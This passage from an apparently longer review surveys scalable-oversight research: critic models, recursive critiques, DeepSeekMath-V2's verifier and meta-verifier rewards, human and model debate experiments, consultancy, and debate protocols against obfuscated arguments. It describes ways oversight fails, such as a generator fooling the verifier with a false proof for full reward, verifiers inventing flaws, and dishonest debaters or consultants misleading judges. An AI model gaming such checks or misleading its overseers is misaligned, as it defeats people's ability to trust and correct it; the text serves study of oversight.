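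Neither of the OpenAI critic studies trained a model on the assisted judgements, which is the purpose of the 2018 procedure. McAleese and colleagues thought a proper comparison would be too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that a critic's consistent biases could make the training data worse. They called critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling. Later researchers also put critics into debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that critics in debates helped some weaker judges but not others.

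### Critiques of critiques

Saunders and colleagues had suggested "critiquers of critiquers" as future work. The suggestion makes sense only if a critique is easier to judge than to write. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this, first without any AI. (They are a different group from the one that measured how RLHF misleads raters.)

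Thirty-two graduates worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, with 64 questions for each of five tasks. Some participants answered a question directly. Others wrote a critique, which meant reading two of those answers with their reasoning, comparing them and giving their own answer. A third group read two answers and two critiques before answering. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each stage.

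Any extra participant might improve the result, so the researchers also tested a majority vote among critiques that took the same total effort as one critique of critiques. The last column below gives the vote's accuracy.

| Task | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
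| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, and participants usually became faster and more confident. Wen and colleagues conclude that critiques of critiques are easier than critiques. But critiques of critiques beat a vote by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, or one question out of 64. Most of the improvement came from having more people look at the question, and the second level added much by itself only in mathematics. A third level, tested on mathematics and English reading, beat votes of equal effort by 2.6 to 5.5 points.

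In the next experiment, participants judged answers and critiques from two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. The questions were harder, and the models did better on them than the participants did unaided. On English reading, people got 34.4% right alone. After reading two answers by the larger model, they got 67.2%, slightly above the model's own 65.6%. Adding critiques lowered their score to 64.1%, and adding critiques of those critiques raised it to 71.9%. In the other three combinations of model and subject, adding critiques of critiques lowered the score. Reading the models' answers clearly improved people's judgement, but there is little sign that further levels of critique kept improving it.

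The models struggled to do the whole procedure without people. Wen and colleagues took questions that a model usually got wrong and grouped them by how many of the two answers given to the critic were right. Qwen2.5-14B's critique reached the right answer 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 55.5% when one was right, and 1.1% when both were wrong. The critic mostly endorsed whatever the two answers agreed on. These models were small and had no special training as critics, but the result illustrates why a series of helpers copied from one model may provide little protection against their shared mistakes.

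An alleged error is easiest to judge when it comes with something the judge can check, such as an input that makes a program fail. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use checkable objections to compare models on mathematics problems whose full solutions people may be unable to check. An answer counts as correct unless a critic model makes a specific objection that is upheld. Other models rule on the objection first, and if they disagree, a person decides that one point. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that other critics might find errors in an answer that these critics failed to refute. The method also suits mathematics and programming much better than subjects where errors can't be traced to a specific place.

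### Checking the checker of mathematical proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek used critics for training on a larger scale. Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, but a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to grade proofs and used its grades as the reward when training a model to write them.

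They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts graded a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier then learned to read a proof, describe its problems and predict the grade. If the expert's grade is s and the verifier's is s′, its reward is

1 − |s′ − s|,

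provided that it uses the required format. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert graded 0 gets half the reward.

This formula rewards the verifier for its grade, regardless of the reasons it gives. The verifier can therefore give a bad proof a 0, cite a flaw that isn't there, and still receive the full reward. Invented flaws like the bugs CriticGPT made up would be a serious problem in such a system, because a proof-writing model that tried to repair them would learn very little.

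The solution was a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks the verifier's analysis. Experts graded a set of analyses on whether the flaws existed and justified the grade, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. The verifier's reward became

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where m is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. An invented flaw with m = 0 now earns nothing, even if the proof's grade is right. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. That improvement is less certain than it looks, because the meta-verifier measured it, and the verifier had trained to satisfy the meta-verifier.

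The third model, the generator, writes the proofs. At first, if it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded both parts:

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade that the generator gives itself, and m is the grade for the generator's analysis of its own work. Some possible results are:

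| Verifier's grade for the proof | What the generator writes about it | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Grades itself 1, with a sound analysis | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Grades itself 0.5 and names the real flaws | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Grades itself 1 | At most 0.50 |
| 0 | Grades itself 0 and names the real flaws | 0.24 |
| 0 | Grades itself 1 | 0.00 |

If the verifier notices a mistake, the generator always receives a higher reward for admitting it than for hiding it, and a still higher reward for correcting it. But a generator that fools the verifier with a false proof, and calls the proof perfect, can receive the full reward of 1.00.

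As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new examples. The researchers first had the verifier write several analyses of each new proof to help experts grade it. The experts were now mostly checking alleged flaws, which was the meta-verifier's job, so the researchers automated the procedure. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every alleged flaw several times. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade held up, the proof received that grade. If no alleged flaw held up, it received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and its grades agreed well with those of experts in spot checks.

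Repeated checks help a great deal with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. Suppose it has a 5% chance of detecting a certain flaw each time it checks the proof, and that these chances are independent. The probability of missing the flaw 64 times in a row is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. With a 1% chance of detection, it is 53%. If the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, repetition doesn't help, and the false proof enters the training data with a perfect grade.

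Human graders confirmed that the final model could write good proofs. For the hardest problems, it kept a pool of at least 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its attempt. So a chain of trained checkers can be good enough to train a strong model, at least in a subject where a flaw is usually a definite step that an expert can inspect.

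### Recursion in practice

Leike and colleagues proposed training each model on judgements made with the last one's help. Most of these projects did only part of this.

| Project | Help available to the final judge | Final judge | Did the judgements train the next model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book summaries | Usually three levels of summaries | A person | Yes |
| Critiques of summaries | One level of critique | A person | No |
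| CriticGPT | One level of critique | A person | No |
| Recursive self-critiquing | Up to two levels of critique | A person, or a model in some tests | No |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A verifier, checked by a meta-verifier | Experts at first, models in the last two rounds | Yes |

The book project is recursive in the 2018 sense, and Wu and colleagues present it as a form of recursive reward modelling. It was unusually simple because every helper did the same job as the model it helped to judge, and a program decided how to split the work. DeepSeek's project came close to the 2018 procedure while experts were grading new proofs with the verifier's help. It later continued the series of models without human graders.

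DeepSeek also merged the roles. Each new generator started as a copy of the verifier, and from the second round the verifier started from a model that could both write and check proofs. The two may therefore overlook the same mistakes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) compares the training to debate, since one model criticises a proof and another, the meta-verifier, criticises the critique. But the meta-verifier is rewarded for agreeing with experts and, unlike a debater, gains nothing by defeating its opponent.

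### Judging research

One of the 2018 examples was an agent that writes research papers, with help from a reviewing agent that assesses whether the papers are interesting and new. Models now do open-ended research, so researchers can test whether models can also judge it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. The best model matched expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

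Li and colleagues imagine an agent that carries out a project in quantitative social science. It has to make many decisions, often with several plausible choices, and follow rules that its instructions don't state. For example, it should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then pick the most surprising one to analyse. If it did, a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper would probably miss it.

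Training the reviewing agent would also be difficult. DeepSeek could train its verifier on expert grades because an alleged gap in a proof usually either exists or doesn't. But experts can reasonably disagree about whether a research idea is promising, and developers might wait years to learn which ideas were worth pursuing.

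## Debates about a text the judge cannot read, 2022–2024

Irving and Askell warned in 2019 that good test questions for debate are hard to find. A group at New York University found some by asking about long stories that the debaters had read but the judge had not.

### Stories as a substitute for expertise

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts that average about 5,000 tokens. Most of the texts are old science-fiction stories. The question writers read each text in full, and two groups of readers then tried to answer. One group had no time limit, and a question stayed in the set only if most of them agreed on the answer and thought the question was unambiguous. The other group had 45 seconds per question to skim the text or search it for keywords. The hard part of the set consists of the questions that most of this second group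 got wrong, which is about half of the total. The majority answer among careful readers was right for 89.1% of the hard questions.

One question is about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver its human passengers unharmed to its masters. A tempting wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters.

General knowledge is little help in answering questions about an invented story, so a judge who hasn't read the story has to rely on people or models who have. Her position resembles that of someone supervising a model that knows more than she does. The handwritten-digit experiment used the same information asymmetry, with an image instead of a story. This setup represents only a gap in knowledge, because the judge can reason as well as the debaters and could answer the question herself after half an hour or so of reading. A person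 supervising a much more capable model might not be able to follow its reasoning no matter how much time she had.

### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to defend either the right answer to a question about a story or a tempting wrong one. Each writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three excerpts from the story to support it. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers, which are harder to defend.

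The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question and could open the whole story during that time. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' excerpts, and some saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and had seemed the most tempting to careful readers. On these questions, excerpts raised judges' accuracy from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%, but adding arguments didn't raise it further (71.7%). In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had decided to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them, but these judges were as accurate as the others.

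The two arguments in this experiment did not respond to each other, so a misleading argument went unanswered. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) addressed this by having ten writers attack the existing arguments. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges from a trial round, gave them up to five minutes per judgement, and let them abstain if they were unsure.

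Judges who saw the story and the excerpts chose correctly 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments got 72.8%, and after reading the counter-arguments as well they got 72.2%. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the arguments still made no difference.

Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, because every type of argument and counter-argument averaged above 7 out of 10 when the researchers rated a sample. The questions may be part of the explanation, since some were about things like a story's mood, where a reader could reasonably defend either answer.

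### Student debaters and the consultant

The next study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), differed from the previous one in several ways. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. The judge never saw the story, and began by stating how likely she thought each of two answers was. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, each defending an assigned answer, and then everyone took turns until the judge chose to stop. She could question and challenge the debaters in every round.

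A debater's speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew those words came from the story.

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability she gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds she requested. A judge who gives each answer 50% and requests no extra rounds scores −1. If she gives one answer 90%, she scores about −0.15 when it is right and −3.3 when it is wrong, before the deduction for extra rounds. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for requesting fewer rounds.

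Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer before the judge. The researchers assigned the consultant the right answer half of the time, and the judge didn't know when. She could question the consultant for as many rounds as she liked. The consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge got as much text per round as in a debate.

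Consultancy has become the usual comparison for debate because it is a pessimistic version of RLHF. The rater in RLHF also deals with one model that she can't fully trust, though that model may mislead her only occasionally. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday use of a model has the same structure, since the user usually sees a single answer and decides whether to accept it. Consultancy and debate scores are also comparable because consultants argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who believes every consultant will therefore be right half of the time, the same as a judge who picks between two debaters at random.

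The study covered 413 sessions, some with people as the experts and some with GPT-4. All the judges were people.

| Experts | Judge accuracy in debates | Judge accuracy in consultancies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human experts, judges were right 10 percentage points more often in debates than in consultancies, a difference that was just statistically significant. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage, which an opponent could have quoted.

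GPT-4 was poor at debating and even worse at defending wrong answers. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. The lack of any benefit from debate with GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence about debates between more capable models.

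The researchers added consultancy four months after the debates began, so practice may have affected the two conditions differently. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the study, Bowman (2023) said that the students had needed several hours a week for several months to reach 84% accuracy, and that judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy, with the average judge scoring above −1 only in human debates. In the other three conditions, judges would have done better on average by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

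### Language models as debaters

Three months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported a clear benefit from debates between models. They used stories because debates without hidden information had not helped the models they tried first. Their debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified, and judges were to trust only the verified ones.

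The main debater was GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model that couldn't see the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The consultants chose their speeches the same way. Twenty-one people and several language models served as judges.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

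The model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed more than half of the gap. People were also better at knowing when their verdicts were reliable. When the researchers kept only the debate verdicts that people gave with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%.

Judges can sometimes guess an answer without any debate, so the benefit of debate varies. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a judge based on Claude 2 was right 67% of the time when it saw only the question and two answers. After training on debates with one argument per side, a similar judge was right 77.7% of the time.

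Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth more often. They built 20 debaters from four models, using different amounts of selection and revision, and ran a tournament. They rated each debater on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The ratings depend only on who wins, so developers could calculate them without knowing the right answers.

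Debaters with higher ratings gained more when defending the right answer than the wrong one. When a debater faced a copy of itself, the model judge was more accurate if that debater had a higher rating. In consultancy, by contrast, selecting more persuasive speeches helped dishonest consultants most, and judges became less accurate.

This supports the hope that rewarding debaters for winning will favour the truth, but the evidence is limited. GPT-4-Turbo is more persuasive than weaker models partly because it reads better and finds better quotations, so its debates might help judges more for that reason alone. Selection also helped within a single model, where differences in reading ability are a less likely explanation. With human judges, however, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in every experiment with GPT-4 debaters, with or without selection of speeches, and fell with two much weaker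 debaters.

The models' earlier training may also have helped the debater arguing for the correct answer. RLHF had taught the models to be honest, and debaters assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded, which made the judge's job easy. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing tempting wrong answers, but they did not know whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive.

### Why some experiments found a benefit

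The four experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can explain their results.

| Experiment | What the judge could see of the story | Rounds | Compared with | Did the debate help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, first experiment | All of it for 90 seconds, plus excerpts | 1 | The same without arguments | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, second experiment | All of it for up to 5 minutes per judgement, plus excerpts | 2 | The same without arguments | No |
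| Michael and colleagues, human experts | Quotations only | 2.7 on average | Consultancy | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | 3 | Consultancy, or no help | Yes |

Length is probably not the main reason. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after only one or two rounds, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found one-round debates as useful as two-round ones. The evidence for human judges is less clear. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges reached a quarter of their mistaken verdicts after just the first round, before either side could reply.

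The benefit also doesn't seem to depend on the judge asking questions. Khan and colleagues found that people were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read the transcript.

Verified quotations matter a great deal, but judges in the two unsuccessful experiments also had genuine excerpts. The difference is that the comparison group had them too. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the best excerpts from both sides and some time with the story. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts are better than one unreliable expert. The answer to the first question can be no and the answer to the second yes without contradiction.

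Khan and colleagues gave a GPT-4-Turbo judge only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy because they helped the dishonest side more. This agrees with the earlier null results, although Khan and colleagues did not repeat the test with human judges.

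Changes in prompts and rules probably explain why GPT-4 debates failed in 2023 and succeeded a few months later. In Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges, GPT-4 debaters beat consultants even without selecting their speeches. The models had hardly changed between the two studies, but the prompts were different and judges could no longer end a debate early.

### Supplying evidence or helping to reason

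One objection to these results is that the debaters were mostly telling the judge what the story said. In the example about the alien ship, the liar argued that only bounty hunters would insist on unharmed captives. The honest side could quote a line in which the ship says its masters merely want to question and examine the passengers, which leaves the judge little need for an argument. Of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Bowman acknowledged that in a long enough debate about a story, the debaters would end up quoting all of it, and the judge could read the story and ignore everything else.

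More evidence cannot fully explain why judges did better with debaters than with consultants. In Michael and colleagues' study, the human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, while the debaters revealed only 3.5%. Having an opponent mattered because the opponent could reveal the passage that a dishonest expert would leave out.

The experiments provide good evidence that opposing debaters can find the important facts in a text the judge hasn't read, but little evidence that debate helps a judge follow reasoning she couldn't have followed alone. The method is promising for questions about a long contract or a large set of records, where a debater can point to a line that anyone can check. It is less so for questions that depend on an expert's intuition, which may not rest on anything a debater can quote. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified evidence, a debater could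 invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

The stories also don't test the obfuscated argument problem that OpenAI encountered in its physics puzzles. Each debate was short, and a well-chosen quotation could settle many of the questions.

### Consultants who choose their side

Some researchers also think consultancy makes debate look better than it is, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time and a real model usually doesn't. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 74% of human consultancies overall and in 60% of those with a dishonest consultant. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. With a consultant that was honest 90% of the time, the same judges would be right about 85% of the time, roughly as often as in the debates. If they believed everything the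 consultant said, they would be right 90% of the time.

The post *Open consultancy* proposes letting the consultant choose its answer and training it to be as convincing as possible. If the best case for the truth is usually more convincing than the best case for a falsehood, even a deceptive model will learn to defend the truth, because that earns more reward. The post recommends this version as the standard comparison.

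One of the researchers behind the New York University study replied that they had used the even split to measure how much information judges got from each method, not as a practical way to answer questions. He added that a debater could also choose its own answer, and that this kind of debate would be the fair comparison. Akbir Khan doubted that the truth would be more convincing when a judge hears only one side. He said he could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who read only one might accept either. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that judges did well when a consultant chose the right answer and badly when it chose the wrong one, which is when supervision matters most.

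*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared debate with single and double consultancy, using models trained for each role. In double consultancy, the judge reads arguments from one consultant for each answer, but neither consultant responds to the other. Comparing it with debate shows how much of debate's advantage comes from the debaters answering each other.

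| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beat the single consultant by 9 percentage points on both easy and hard questions. Hearing both sides accounted for 8.7 of those points on easy questions and 5.3 on hard ones. The debaters' replies to each other could have added at most the remaining 3.7 points on hard questions.

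## Debate rules for debaters with limited computing power, 2023–2026

Obfuscated arguments can make debate fail because real models, unlike the debaters in the theorems of 2018 and 2020, have limited computing power. Since 2023, a small group of theorists around Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving has looked for rules that let an honest debater win without far more computing power than its opponent.

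### Human judgement as an oracle

In the 2018 theorem, the judge was a program whose code a theorist could in principle analyse. Since nobody has such code for a human judge, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, complexity theory's term for a black box that answers a question in one step. The questions are small and have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw.

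The debaters and the judge can all consult the oracle, but only the judge's questions take up human time, because developers have to ask a real person to answer them. When a debater consults the oracle, the model predicts what a person would say.

The black box is also a reason to have two debaters. For problems with a precise mathematical definition, a weak checker can verify the answers of a single powerful prover, and a 1992 theorem extends this to every problem in PSPACE. The theorem fails when the computation includes queries to a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that adding a competing debater makes efficient checking possible again.

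### Writing out every step

Their basic protocol has three moves:

1. Alice carries out the whole task and writes down every step, including her predictions of what people would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one question to a person. If the step is right, Alice's answer stands. Otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the same work and comparing. If all her steps are right, Bob can't find an error no matter how much computing power he has. For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The method is called "doubly-efficient debate" because both the honest debater and the judge can do their jobs with limited computing power.

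Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and gives instructions for reviewing the literature. Alice finds the studies, throws out the flawed ones, runs the statistics, and quotes the text that justifies each decision. Bob objects that she should have kept one of the studies she threw out, so the judge only has to decide about that study.

People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so in the full version Alice states the probability that a rater would see a clear flaw. If she says 75% and Bob objects, the judge polls multiple raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. If Bob doesn't object, the study counts as flawed with 75% probability. Each debater supplies a random number and the sum determines the result, so neither can control the outcome alone.

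The number of questions to people doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can still be absurdly large. With the constants printed in the paper, a dispute over a single step can take about 20 million ratings, because the judge has to measure the raters' opinion to within a sixth of a percentage point. The proof only needed some constant to exist. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, with different constants, mainly to learn Lean.)

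The guarantee also requires that small shifts in opinion have limited effects. If every rater's probability of saying yes moves by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must move by at most Kδ, for some number K. The number of ratings grows with K², so for a task of 10,000 steps, K has to be well below 100 for debate to save much work over checking every step. Each of the later protocols has a similar condition.

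Doubly-efficient debate covers any problem whose solution people could verify by reading through a written argument of polynomial length. Alice may also come up with the solution herself, for instance by proposing and justifying her own plan for the caffeine review. The main restriction is that she must write out the argument in full.

### How little the judge has to read

The judge in this protocol skips almost all of what Alice wrote. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge must read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict.

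Their method lets the debaters dispute the computation of the judge's verdict. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the whole calculation a careful judge would use to decide the winner, as a circuit of simple logic gates. Bob points to one gate, and the judge reads his pointer, the gate's two inputs and its output. For a circuit with m gates, the judge reads log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

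Using this trick, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for essentially every problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read a number of bits proportional only to log n, where n is the length of the question. They give around 20 bits for a question a million bits long. That is the minimum if the answer can depend on any bit of the question, since a judge who reads 20 bits can reach only about a million different places in it. If the judge's calculation takes n² gates, the method needs 43 bits for a question of the same length.

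The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments. The 43 bits also come from a formal transcript, and a person deciding whether a study is flawed will need to read more than that.

### Arguments too long to write out

A model may reach an answer quickly in a way that people can't check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a rule of thumb learned from training data. A full justification of the rule that people could follow might be about as long as the data. To justify a program this fully, Alice would have to document every part so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any objection Bob might raise.

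Expanding only the disputed part of an argument is appealing because the debater writes far less. Suppose Alice solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument has a million steps. If Bob picks one of Alice's steps and she expands only that one, she writes about 2,000.

This works if Bob knows which step to pick. In an obfuscated argument he doesn't, and expanding every step brings back the full million. The theorists tried letting Bob test whether Alice could solve the kind of problem her argument relied on. If it assumed that she could find the prime factors of huge numbers, Bob would multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice to factor the result. But for some kinds of problem, nobody can efficiently make up a realistic example together with its solution. The theorists also lacked a usable way to define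 when two problems are similar enough for the test to be fair, and they moved on to a different protocol.

### Bob estimates, Alice chooses

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published prover-estimator debate in June 2025. The July 2026 version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), adds three authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who found and fixed an error in the main theorem. The protocol changes both debaters' jobs. Alice, the prover, splits claims into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find her mistake and only says how likely each claim is to be true.

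The debate begins with Alice's answer and Bob's probability that the answer to the question is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The judge works out what these imply for the current claim. Alice gains if they differ from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
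5. Alice picks the subclaim for the next round.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If Bob gave a claim a 30% probability, Alice said that was too low, and his new numbers imply 80%, she earns 0.5 times the stakes for that round. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and the debaters compare the verdict with Bob's probability.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob had to guess where to attack. Under the new rules, he can say that the main claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, and Alice has to bet against one of them. If she bets that 90% is too low for some subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing.

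Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this reasoning extends to any strategy Alice might use. For each strategy there is a Bob, with not too much more computing power than Alice, whose probabilities she cannot distinguish from the truth on average. A dishonest Alice therefore earns almost nothing beyond a small opening reward, which she gets only to the extent that her answers are right. Developers could also use her average earnings to check whether training had succeeded.

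However, the theorem proves only that such a Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Ordinary training would have to find him some other way. His estimates also take a lot of computation, because he needs a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The bound on his size contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the theorem is useful only when each split is small.

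### Stability

Rewarding an honest Alice requires a further condition. Suppose her claim is true and rests on 100 steps, all correct and all necessary. Bob can insist that the claim is false, say that exactly one step is wrong, and give each step a 99% chance of being right. His numbers are again consistent, and whichever step Alice picks, he is off by only one percentage point. Alice earns almost nothing, even though she knows her claim is true. Bob would play the same way against an obfuscated argument, so the rules don't distinguish the two cases.

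Alice can avoid this by using an argument that depends less heavily on each part. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if the chance that these errors change the conclusion is always at most ρε. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has ρ = 100. A majority vote among many studies, two thirds of which support the conclusion, has a ρ of about 4.

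Stability limits how well Bob can hide a lie. If he is wrong by 80 percentage points about the main claim and ρ is 4, he must either contradict himself or be wrong by at least 20 points about some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim. The stakes are multiplied by ρ every round, so an error a quarter of the size is penalized just as much. Eventually, either his estimates contradict each other or the human judge exposes him.

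The guarantee for Alice holds if she has a stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it. The guarantee against her doesn't need either condition. If she can find only unstable arguments, she loses even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety.

The 2025 version defined stability using Bob's probability for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones, which caused the error. The new definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

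It is unclear how many true conclusions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, reported a proof, based on the original definition, that a conclusion has a stable argument if there is enough independent evidence for the claims that people judge directly. The judge would then need a reason to believe that the evidence is independent, unlike, for example, three newspaper reports that all rely on the same press release.

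### Barnes's reply

Beth Barnes, who had led the physics debates at OpenAI, was impressed by the mathematics. But she wrote in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the result should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought that the protocol did not solve the examples she and Christiano had given in 2020, and that the paper's title was a bit misleading.

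Debate protocols could always reject every argument that might be obfuscated, and prover-estimator debate still rejects many honest arguments along with the dishonest ones. Barnes pointed out that the stability requirement rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The 2026 definition does not strictly exclude such proofs, but for them ρ equals the number of subclaims, and the protocol loses its advantage over searching everything.

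She saw two ways out. One is that the problem may be rare, either because liars can't build obfuscated arguments for most false claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also mentioned a counterexample from Christiano, a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. Such a model may translate a sentence correctly without having any short argument for its translation.

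The other is a protocol that can detect when debaters would know where a flaw was if there was one. Mathematicians have this kind of knowledge when they quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right. Their arguments can be long and fragile and still deserve trust, because an opponent with the same knowledge would go directly to any flawed step.

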